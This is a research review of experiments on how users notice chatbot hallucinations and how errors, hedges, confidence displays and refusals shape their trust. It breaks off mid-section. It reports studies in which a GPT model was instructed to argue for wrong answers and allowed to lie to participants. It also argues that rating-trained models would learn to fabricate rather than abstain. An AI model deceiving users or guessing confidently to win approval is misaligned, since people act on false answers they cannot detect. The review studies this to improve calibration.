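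In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of models working through medical cases. The rate was 1.7% for the best models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and 26.7% for the worst, Qwen3 Next 80B. Most were reasoning errors, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and invented information was rare. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered about a fifth of SimpleQA questions wrong. These results are compatible because the medical models had the relevant facts in front of them, while SimpleQA requires models to recall obscure facts.

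None of these figures describes the newest models in everyday use, but they suggest that how many fabrications a user sees depends heavily on what they ask for. Someone who asks a good model for obscure dates may see many more than someone who mostly has it work from facts it is given.

### Do people notice rarer errors less often?

False answers were common in most of these experiments, making up two-thirds of the answers in the search experiment and 30% in the quiz. A user who gets one false answer in fifty might notice a smaller share of them.

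Research on visual search gives one reason to expect that users will overlook a larger share of hallucinations when hallucinations are rare. People looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything may require stronger evidence before reporting a target, or may stop looking sooner.

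Signal detection theory predicts part of this even for a perfectly rational user. The invented user from the earlier example notices 25% of false answers and wrongly suspects 5% of true ones when 8% of answers are false. The table shows how these results change per 10,000 answers as errors become rarer. It assumes that the user's sensitivity (a d′ of 0.97) and the harm from errors and needless checks stay the same, and that the user knows the error rate and always sets the best criterion. That criterion becomes stricter as errors become rarer, because suspicion is justified less often.

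| Share of answers that are false | False answers | Noticed | Accepted | Share noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 800 | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| 4% | 400 | 30 | 370 | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 3 | 197 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 or 1 | about 100 | 0.2% |

Halving the error rate from 8% to 4% cuts the number of accepted falsehoods by only 38%, because the user becomes less watchful as the model improves. The number of errors the user notices falls by 85%, from 200 to 30, so the model would seem to have improved more than it had. Real users don't know the error rate, so their watchfulness would probably change less sharply.

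Pak and colleagues describe a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder: more advanced and reliable automation improves performance while it works, but does more harm when it fails because people have come to depend on it. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had encountered an early error accepted a later wrong diagnosis less often than the others did. Experience of errors seems to have kept them alert, and users of a model that rarely errs get little of that experience.

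Nobody appears to have directly tested how the hallucination rate affects the number of errors that people using language models notice. None of the experiments above did, and comparing them would be misleading because their tasks and instructions differed so much. In the closest test, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model rather than a person reviewed financial figures that another AI had drafted from company reports. As expected, it checked more when the researchers told it that the error rate was higher. However, it knew the true rate, which chatbot users don't, and the result is not evidence about people.

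A proper test would have to use the same false answers at every error rate, so that rarer errors were not also subtler, and it could not ask participants to look for mistakes. It would also take a lot of work, because at an error rate of 2%, each student in a quiz like Pak's would have to answer 450 questions instead of 30 to encounter nine hallucinations.

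## What happens to trust when an error is noticed and when it is missed?

If users lose trust only because of errors they notice, a missed hallucination should leave their trust roughly unchanged. Testing this requires measuring both whether each person noticed the error and how much they trusted the model afterwards. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, first posted November 2025 and since revised) reports an experiment that measured both.

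### An experiment with planted errors

Park and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. Nobody saw a second item, so an error in one answer could not affect trust in the next.

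The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a collection of moral scenarios that carry a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Each situation appeared with two verdicts, one that matched the label and one that contradicted it. The reasoning was either clean or contained one planted error. To take an invented example, suppose the picture shows a man sitting in a reserved seat on a bus:

- an omission would leave out the fact that the seat is reserved
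- a contradiction would call the seat reserved and later say that anyone may use it
- a hallucination would mention a pregnant woman standing next to him who isn't in the picture

Participants then answered three questions, always in the same order. They first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgements.

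| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 16% of people reported an error in reasoning that had none, so some of the "yes" answers in the other rows must also be unfounded suspicion. Counting those 16% as false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.7 for omissions. Participants caught far more hallucinations here than in most experiments where people had a task to finish, probably because the researchers asked about errors directly and participants could check the reasoning against the picture.

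### Trust after noticed and missed errors

Park and colleagues then divided the people who had seen flawed reasoning by whether they had reported an error.

| Group | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed reasoning, error noticed | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Flawed reasoning, error missed | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Clean reasoning, everyone | 4.21 | 3.23 |

People who noticed the error trusted the model 1.13 points less than people who missed it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between people who missed an error and people who saw reasoning without errors. They concluded that people who don't notice an error rely on the model as though there were none.

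That conclusion is probably a little too strong. The group that saw clean reasoning includes the 16% who thought they had found an error, while the group that missed an error includes only people who said there was none. If the 16% trusted the model about as little as others who reported an error (1.99), the rest of the group that saw clean reasoning would have averaged about 3.46. People who missed an error trusted the model about a third of a point less than that. With groups of this size, a gap that small could be chance, or some people who answered "no" may have had a vague doubt that they couldn't express in a yes/no answer.

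The researchers also counted how often people missed an error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. This misplaced confidence occurred with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of hallucinations, so it was about twice as common with omissions as with hallucinations. An appendix gives 42% and 35% for omissions, depending on the verdict, which can't average out to 27.5%, but omissions are well ahead in both versions.

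### How much of the difference between errors comes from noticing?

Hallucinations lowered trust more than omissions did, and people also noticed them more often. Rice and McCarley raised a similar question about false alarms and misses. The averages that Park and colleagues published allow a rough test. Suppose that everyone who noticed an error had the same trust, 1.99, and everyone who missed one had 3.12, whatever the type of error. If q is the share of people who noticed, average trust should then be

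predicted trust = q × 1.99 + (1 − q) × 3.12

| Error | Noticed | Predicted trust | Observed trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.37 | 2.22 |

The predicted gap between omissions and hallucinations is 0.30 points and the observed gap is 0.64, so differences in noticing account for about half of the observed gap. Contradictions fit the prediction almost exactly. This estimate uses only group averages and assumes that trust was equal within the noticed and missed groups.

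The other half suggests that the assumption is wrong, and that noticing a hallucination damages trust more than noticing an omission. If trust averaged 3.12 among people who missed an error in every condition, it would have averaged 1.76 among those who noticed a hallucination and 2.46 among those who noticed an omission. That difference would be reasonable. As Park and colleagues point out, the writer may have left out a step because it seemed too obvious to mention, but that doesn't excuse describing a person who isn't in the picture. The published figures don't break trust down by both error type and whether people noticed the error, so checking this would require the raw data.

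### Does noticing cause the loss of trust?

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they could control which participants were shown an error but not which of them noticed it. As in Skitka's flight experiment, participants may have noticed errors because they were already suspicious. Those who noticed an error and those who missed it would then differ in trust even if noticing had no effect.

Their data include a clear example of another cause. When the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, participants reported more errors and trusted the model much less, even when the reasoning was clean.

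| Reasoning | Matching verdict: reported an error | Trust | Contradicting verdict: reported an error | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

Participants seem to have become more suspicious when they disliked a verdict, but no better at detecting errors. For hallucinations, their sensitivity was about 1.8 when the verdict matched the label and 1.4 when it didn't, so they reported more errors because they used a more lenient criterion for reporting one.

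Trust differed by 1.13 points between people who noticed an error and people who missed one, but part of that gap may come from the verdicts they had seen. If the conditions had equal numbers of participants, about 60% of those who noticed an error had seen a contradicting verdict, compared with 36% of those who missed one. A contradicting verdict lowered trust by an average of 1.6 points when the reasoning was flawed and 2.5 points when it was clean. The difference in verdicts alone would therefore produce a gap of about 0.4 to 0.6 points, between a third and a half of the total.

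The researchers controlled whether people saw a hallucination, so comparing those who did with those who didn't avoids the problem of who notices. People who saw a hallucination trusted the model 1.01 points less than people who saw clean reasoning, so the hallucination very probably lowered trust. Each situation appeared with only one kind of reasoning, however, so differences between the situations could explain part of the gap. The share of people reporting an error was also 51 percentage points higher among those who saw a hallucination. If the whole fall in trust came from those extra people, they must have lost about 2 points each on average, well above 1.13.

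The simple comparison may therefore overstate the effect of noticing, because of the verdicts, or understate it. Hallucinations may also have slightly lowered the trust of people who answered "no", as the corrected baseline suggests. The data can't separate these explanations, but they make it unlikely that noticing has no effect, because a large fall in trust accompanied a large rise in error reports, and omissions, which people noticed less, reduced trust less.

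Another weakness is that people were asked about errors before they rated their trust. Those who reported an error in the reasoning may have felt obliged to give a low rating for consistency. The error question also prompts people to look for errors, and chatbots rarely give such a prompt. Both effects would make the link between noticing an error and trust look stronger than it is in ordinary use.

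Moral judgement is also an unusual subject because a reader can't look up whether a verdict is right. Agreement with the verdict may therefore matter more to trust than it would for a date or a dosage, and agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82). The researchers chose the subject partly because verdicts can't be looked up, which makes it a hard case for scrutiny. Participants only gave ratings and made no decisions with the model's help, so the experiment did not directly test whether they would have used its answers.

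### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They assigned each item at random to a hedged version with words such as "might" and "perhaps", a neutral version, or a confident version with words such as "definitely" and "clearly".

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
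| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny without reducing trust.

The rates in the table seem to include the condition with clean reasoning, because their average (46%) is close to the average for all four conditions (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed ones (58%). Some of the drop may be because people suspected fewer errors where there were none, which would be an improvement. But the researchers report that the drop was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably also hid some real errors.

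Trust did not clearly rise when fewer people noticed errors, probably because the experiment was too small to detect a rise. If noticing an error lowers trust by 1.13 points, a drop of 10 percentage points in error reports between hedged and confident wording should raise average trust by only 0.11 points. The observed increase was 0.14, but each average has a margin of error of nearly 0.2. The result is therefore compatible with noticing an error lowering trust by the full 1.13 points, and with it having no effect.

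### What users say happened to their trust

Surveys can ask people about hallucinations they have encountered while using chatbots. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, researchers surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited participants through their own university, LinkedIn and email. The 187 who used language models answered questions about their experience with ChatGPT. Of these, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

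These figures don't show how many people keep their trust after noticing a hallucination, because only 68% recalled having met one. Among those people, the share who kept their trust could be anywhere from 25% (17 of every 68), if everyone else said their trust was unchanged, to 72%, if no one else did. This range assumes that the same people answered both questions, but they weren't required to answer both.

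The survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination, also lowered some participants' trust. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another remembered having had many texts summarised and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether. Both had learned that such errors exist and realised that they might have missed some, though neither had just caught one in their own work. This suggests that people can lose trust over errors they never identify.

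Other participants, about 11%, said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One reported trusting the model 100% when a mistake would be acceptable and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The researchers interpret this as calibration, meaning that people match their trust to what the model can do. But these participants were adjusting to how serious an error would be, which doesn't indicate how likely it is. People's descriptions of their own habits may also be unreliable, since some participants who said they always checked the model's output also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically.

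Reactions were similarly mixed in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people respond when chatbots apologise for errors. The apology told users that something had gone wrong, so they didn't have to notice the error themselves. After a hallucination, 17.5% of reactions expressed a complete or future loss of trust, about twice the share after an ordinary factual error (9.2%). Another 20% made trust conditional on the AI's future performance, and 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. People may feel distrust without writing it down, so these percentages are more useful for comparing errors than for estimating how many people lose trust.

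### Confidence in flawed charts

Errors can go unnoticed for a whole working session. For *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people with no training in data visualisation as they each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data on films or cars. In the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced 178 charts with an average of 1.89 design flaws each. Most flaws were fairly small, such as missing units or unsuitable labels, but 22 charts were unusable and another 20 were barely usable. ChatGPT also described things that weren't there, such as colour coding in a chart that had none.

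Participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Several said in interviews that they trusted ChatGPT because it followed their instructions, although the researchers found at least one serious failure of this general kind in 52 of the 60 sessions. One participant described the charts, which averaged 2.4 flaws each, as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". Others expressed general doubts about ChatGPT's accuracy, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data across all 60 sessions.

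When users miss a flaw, it can lead to mistakes that they don't connect with the model. Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong conclusions. Ten were drawn from charts with design problems, and none was copied from ChatGPT's text. Someone who later discovered such a mistake might well blame their own reading of the chart and trust ChatGPT as much as before.

The study is weak evidence about cause because it had no comparison group with good charts. Confidence might have been just as high, or much higher, with flawless charts. The researchers also didn't ask about each flaw, so they can't compare the confidence of people who noticed one with that of people who didn't. Most of the flaws were matters of design, and a chart without units may still answer the user's question. The study does show that users who don't know what to look for can be highly confident in charts that often have serious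 flaws.

### When users can see the evidence

Studies that change what users can see provide better evidence. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), researchers showed people responses with genuine or false explanations, both one at a time and side by side. People trusted a response shown alone as much with a false explanation as with a genuine one, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). When people ranked several responses, false explanations reduced trust. Comparing responses probably makes a false explanation easier to recognise, but most chatbot users see only one answer.

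Citations let users check an answer, but users choose whether to do so. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were random and unrelated to the answer. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. They may have lost trust because the citations were useless, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The comparison by Park and colleagues has the same problem.

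*PaperTrail* (2026) had all 26 participants answer questions about research papers with both an ordinary interface and one that linked each of the model's claims to supporting evidence in the papers. Participants trusted the model less with the second interface (d = 0.44, a moderate difference), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. One explanation the researchers offer is that participants had too little time to edit the text much. The small sample could also have kept the study from detecting a modest change in reliance.

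### Revealing errors at random

Researchers can easily assign errors at random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) did this by giving some participants valid references and others broken or invented ones. To measure how noticing an error affects trust, researchers would also have to randomly assign who knows about it, for example by giving everyone the same false answer and telling a random half that it was false.

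*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to comparing noticed errors with missed ones. In one part, 203 students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that was either always right or always wrong on the first four. A random half were told the correct answer after each question. On the last question, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that the student had been sure of. The chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of the students who had received this feedback and 48% of those who had not. Students who had received feedback also rated it less reliable than the chatbot that had been right, but without feedback the two chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly.

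Feedback was assigned at random, so prior suspicion can't explain this difference. Revealing errors made people less willing to accept the chatbot's next answer. But the size of the effect doesn't apply to a single hallucination, because these students learned of up to four errors in a row, within minutes and from an authoritative source. A user who only suspects that a citation is invented has less reason to be sure the model was wrong.

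## Do users trust an assistant less when it refuses or hedges?

Developers can reduce fabrications by making an assistant abstain more often or hedge (express doubt within an answer, as in "I'm not sure, but..."), but this has a drawback, as raising an alarm's threshold does. In one test of factual questions, a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer, as Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

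Refusals and hedges may also make users think less of the assistant. Experiments so far suggest that people strongly dislike individual refusals, but that refusing or hedging has a smaller and less consistent effect on their trust in the assistant as a whole.

### Hedges placed at random

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four of the eight questions. Some saw only answers without hedges. For the rest, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

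The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from participants' accuracy.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
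| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Hedges made people less willing to accept wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, right ones. On these averages, sensitivity was about the same for hedged and plain answers in the first-person group (d′ about 1.3) and lower for hedged answers in the impersonal group (0.9 against 1.2). The hedges therefore mostly shifted people's criterion for accepting an answer, and randomly placed hedges could be expected to do little else.

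That shift is useful only if errors are common. First-person hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. If e is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, such hedges lead to more correct decisions when

8.4 × e > 3.0 × (1 − e)

This is true when more than about 26% of answers are wrong, or about 43% for impersonal hedges. Half of the answers were wrong in this experiment, so both kinds of hedge helped. With a much more accurate assistant, random hedges would probably do harm, unless accepting a wrong answer was far worse than rejecting a right one.

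Ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups (3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones). But first-person hedges, which prevented more errors overall than impersonal ones, reduced people's willingness to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91. Impersonal hedges did not reduce it.

### Hedges that carry information

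In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that could help people decide which answers to accept. For each question about the capital of a little-known country, participants could accept a simulated assistant's answer or choose to look it up later.

At first, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They accepted about 90% of answers that opened confidently ("I'm certain it's...") and looked up about 90% of those that opened with a hedge. They also accepted about 90% of plain answers, so they treated the lack of a hedge as a sign of certainty. This resembles what Meyer calls reliance.

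Three new groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for accepting a right answer, lost one for accepting a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, people learned within about 20 rounds to accept 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

In the second group, the assistant hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. People averaged 66% in the affected rounds because they passed up answers they should have accepted, but reached 98% once the hedges became accurate. In the third group, the assistant stated five wrong answers confidently. People accepted 73% of these and still averaged only 86% in the later rounds. Unnecessary hedging seemed to do less lasting damage than unwarranted confidence. Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues found the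 same in an earlier betting experiment.

Most users get no such feedback, so they may not learn what an assistant's hedges mean. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants as likely spammers, which may have made people look better at interpreting hedges than they are. They reported which answers people accepted, but not how much people trusted the assistant.

### Confidence scores and citations

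A real assistant's expressions of doubt are less informative than those in the calibrated game. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' measures and showed people a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was again right on half. One group saw no estimates. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on words the model had generated with less certainty.

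| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays significantly changed trust ratings, accuracy or the gap between right and wrong answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them check less, reducing the share of questions on which they clicked a link from 56% to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect overconfident scores are one reason accuracy did not improve. A display meant to encourage caution may therefore reassure people instead, especially if the model rarely gives low confidence scores to its wrong answers.

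*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, combined hedges with citations. Answers came with either a relevant source or an unrelated one, and some began with "I'm not sure". People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. Hedging reduced acceptance from 63% to 57% when the source was relevant and from 60% to 50% when it was unrelated.

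Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedges are especially useful when a citation doesn't support the answer. But the study had only six participants and 60 trials in each condition, so the difference between those two reductions is just two answers. The published percentages also imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted nearly all of the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with relevant ones. They should have had little way of telling the two kinds apart without opening them, so either the percentages contain an error or the results are very noisy. The study didn't measure trust, and although half of the answers were wrong, it doesn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong ones. The finding that hedges encourage checking is plausible, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also reported more internet searches after first-person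 hedges.

### Satisfaction with refusals

Nahar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fabrications and refusals. In February 2026 they asked 599 people in the United States to rate an assistant's replies to 18 general questions. The researchers had prepared true and false answers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistant refused none, 2 or 4 of the questions, depending on the group. Some of the refusing assistants said only that they could not answer, while others added that they had found too little or conflicting information.

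People were most satisfied with true answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. Their average ratings, calculated from the published differences, were roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent could have been due to chance.

Even an explained refusal scored about a point lower than a fabricated answer. If developers trained a model only to maximise these ratings, it would learn never to abstain, however likely its answer was to be wrong. With a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, it would learn to abstain when its answer was likely to be wrong.

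The low ratings did not carry over to the assistant as a whole. At the end, participants rated it on 13 items, including trustworthiness, reliability and usefulness, and the five groups' combined ratings did not differ significantly. People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception, rating the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from hallucinations, so they may have had the most to gain from an assistant that refused.

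Participants didn't need the answers outside the experiment, so a refusal didn't leave them with an unfinished task. Someone who needs an answer for work might judge the assistant more harshly after four refusals in 18 questions. The overall rating also combines trust with qualities such as friendliness, so a small change in trust could go unnoticed.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals made the assistant's other answers seem more credible. Participants did not rate those answers as more accurate, and the researchers take this to mean that people don't see refusals as a sign of a stricter standard for answering. In this experiment, however, the refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers. Half of the remaining answers were therefore false in every group, and participants were right not to rate the refusing assistants' answers higher. An assistant whose refusals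 mostly replaced fabrications might earn more trust over time, at least from users who checked its answers.

### Do users leave after a refusal?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for the effect of refusals in logs of real conversations. Users who receive refusals tend to ask different questions from other users, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But because a language model's replies are partly random, the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil a nearly identical one in another. Comparing such conversations estimates the effect of the refusal itself, provided the users don't differ in some other way that matters.

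Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply, and obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, including GPT-4.1-mini, for which the estimate was close to zero.

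These figures are weak evidence about "I don't know" answers, because the analysis covers only requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were probably about safety. It is also unclear what another message means, since a satisfied user may stop after one answer and a frustrated user may try the refused request again. Kireyev thinks users were retrying in one group where refusals seemed to increase further messages.

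The study didn't follow users over time, so it doesn't show whether those who ended a conversation gave up on the assistant. Kireyev cites research from 2020 in which about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot came after a single failure to make progress. This suggests that some users leave quickly, but the failures may not have caused them to leave, and the research predates today's assistants.

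### Justified and unnecessary refusals

When an assistant refuses, the user doesn't see the answer it withheld. To judge whether the refusal was justified, the user must already know the right answer or look it up, and even then can't be sure what the assistant would have said.

None of these experiments tested whether users can tell a justified "I don't know" from an unnecessary one. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, every question had a known answer, and participants never saw the answer that a refusal had replaced. Explanations made rare refusals more acceptable, but the researchers assigned the reasons, so a convincing explanation was not evidence that the refusal was justified.

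The closest evidence concerns safety refusals, where users can at least judge the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, and the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. The effect of intent could be this small because people hardly considered whether there was a good reason to refuse. It could also be small because they approved of refusing harmful requests and disapproved of refusing harmless ones, and the two reactions cancelled out in the average.

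### Refusals are visible and fabrications often are not

Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one guesses wrongly and the other says it doesn't know. A user who notices a quarter of the wrong answers will see the first assistant fail 5 times and the second 20 times. The two would seem to fail equally often only if the user noticed every wrong answer.

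A stricter threshold for answering makes an assistant produce fewer fabrications, which users often don't notice, and more refusals, which they can't miss. Ratings given on the spot may therefore favour a less cautious assistant, even if users would prefer the cautious one once they knew which answers were false. Raising an alarm's threshold has the opposite effect, because it results in fewer false alarms but more misses, which are harder to notice.

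Several results fit this account. Kireyev describes a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for ordinary replies. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker preference in human ratings used to train models, where raters chose hedged text slightly less often than plain text. A program trained on such ratings gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in the car-buying experiment were more satisfied with the language model's search tool than with ordinary search, even when it led them to worse decisions.

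None of these results shows that people preferred the guesses because they had missed the errors. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest, but participants rated hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than true answers, so at least some had doubts. They may have preferred a doubtful answer to none because it gave them something to check. The main results also don't separate ratings by whether people noticed that an answer was false.

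The role of error visibility is therefore an inference. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of participants which answers were false before they rated their satisfaction. If those participants rated fabrications no higher than refusals, the guessing assistant's advantage would have depended on users not knowing about its errors. Jones and colleagues' experiment supports part of the inference, because students who received no feedback did not rate an always-wrong chatbot as significantly less reliable than an always-right one. But neither chatbot abstained, so the students had no cautious assistant to compare them with.

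## Can users learn that an assistant is unreliable without being told the right answers?

Even if nobody tells users which answers were false, they might gradually learn to distrust a bad assistant, for example because it contradicts things they know. Jones and colleagues expected this. In four experiments, they varied how often an assistant was right, and in three of them they compared people who learned the correct answers with people who didn't. People became warier of a bad assistant only when they had this feedback. Research on human advisers has found that people can sometimes become warier of a bad adviser without feedback, and the way Jones and colleagues chose their questions may explain much of the difference.

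### Five conversations with a right or wrong assistant

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and many had counterintuitive answers. One asked which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards. (It moves forwards.)

Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. Students answered again after each conversation and then saw the correct answer.

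In every group, the assistant agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. The fifth was a question the student had felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The assistant always disagreed on this question, and it was right for about half of the students. If students had switched answers by chance, in line with their stated doubts, about 40% would have adopted the assistant's answer.

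The second experiment repeated this with 128 students and no feedback. The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third assigned feedback at random. Of its 420 students, the 203 described earlier had conversations, and the other 217 saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. On the last question, the assistant now had the harder task of arguing against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of (average confidence 95%). In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback.

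The table gives the share of people who adopted the assistant's answer to the last question. For the fourth experiment, it includes only the people who talked to GPT-5.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Felt unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Felt unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
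| 3, conversation | Felt sure, and was right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | Felt sure, and was right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Felt sure, and was right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint only | Felt sure, and was right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Felt sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The figures on feedback in the paper's abstract come from the conversations in the third experiment and cover only the last question. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant's lead on that question (48% against 38%) could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so a record of errors probably doesn't make an assistant more persuasive. With 97 people in those two groups, a rough calculation leaves room for an advantage of up to about 10 percentage points for the always-right assistant, but not for anything close to the 46 points found with feedback.

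Even with feedback, students only partly learned to distrust an unreliable assistant. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right one, but most of them still accepted its fifth answer. The 80% acceptance rate for the half-right assistant is harder to explain, because being right half the time on two-option questions is no better than chance. Students may have found its argument on the fifth question convincing, but the conversations didn't help them answer correctly. Across the three groups, 51% had the right answer to that question beforehand and 47% afterwards.

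Without feedback, people's confidence in their own answer seemed to matter far more than the assistant's record. The assistant changed 89% of students' answers when they felt unsure and 44% when they felt sure. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, likewise found that people discount advice less on difficult tasks, where they are less confident in their own estimates.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and that people lose it but hardly gain it. Their third experiment doesn't fit this well. Feedback made the always-wrong assistant less persuasive, but it also raised the always-right assistant's success from 38% to 67%, which is unlikely to be chance with about 50 people in each group. Students who had seen the assistant be right four times were easier to talk out of a correct answer, so feedback seems to have raised trust as well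 as lowered it. The first two experiments left little room for such an increase, because the always-right assistant persuaded at least 90% of students with or without feedback.

### Feedback on a prediction aid

Outcome feedback also raised people's use of a good prediction aid in two experiments reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024). The 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first made an estimate alone, then saw one from an AI system that was right about 79% of the time and could revise their own. In half of the conditions, they then learned what the couple had decided.

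The researchers measured how far people moved towards the system's estimate:

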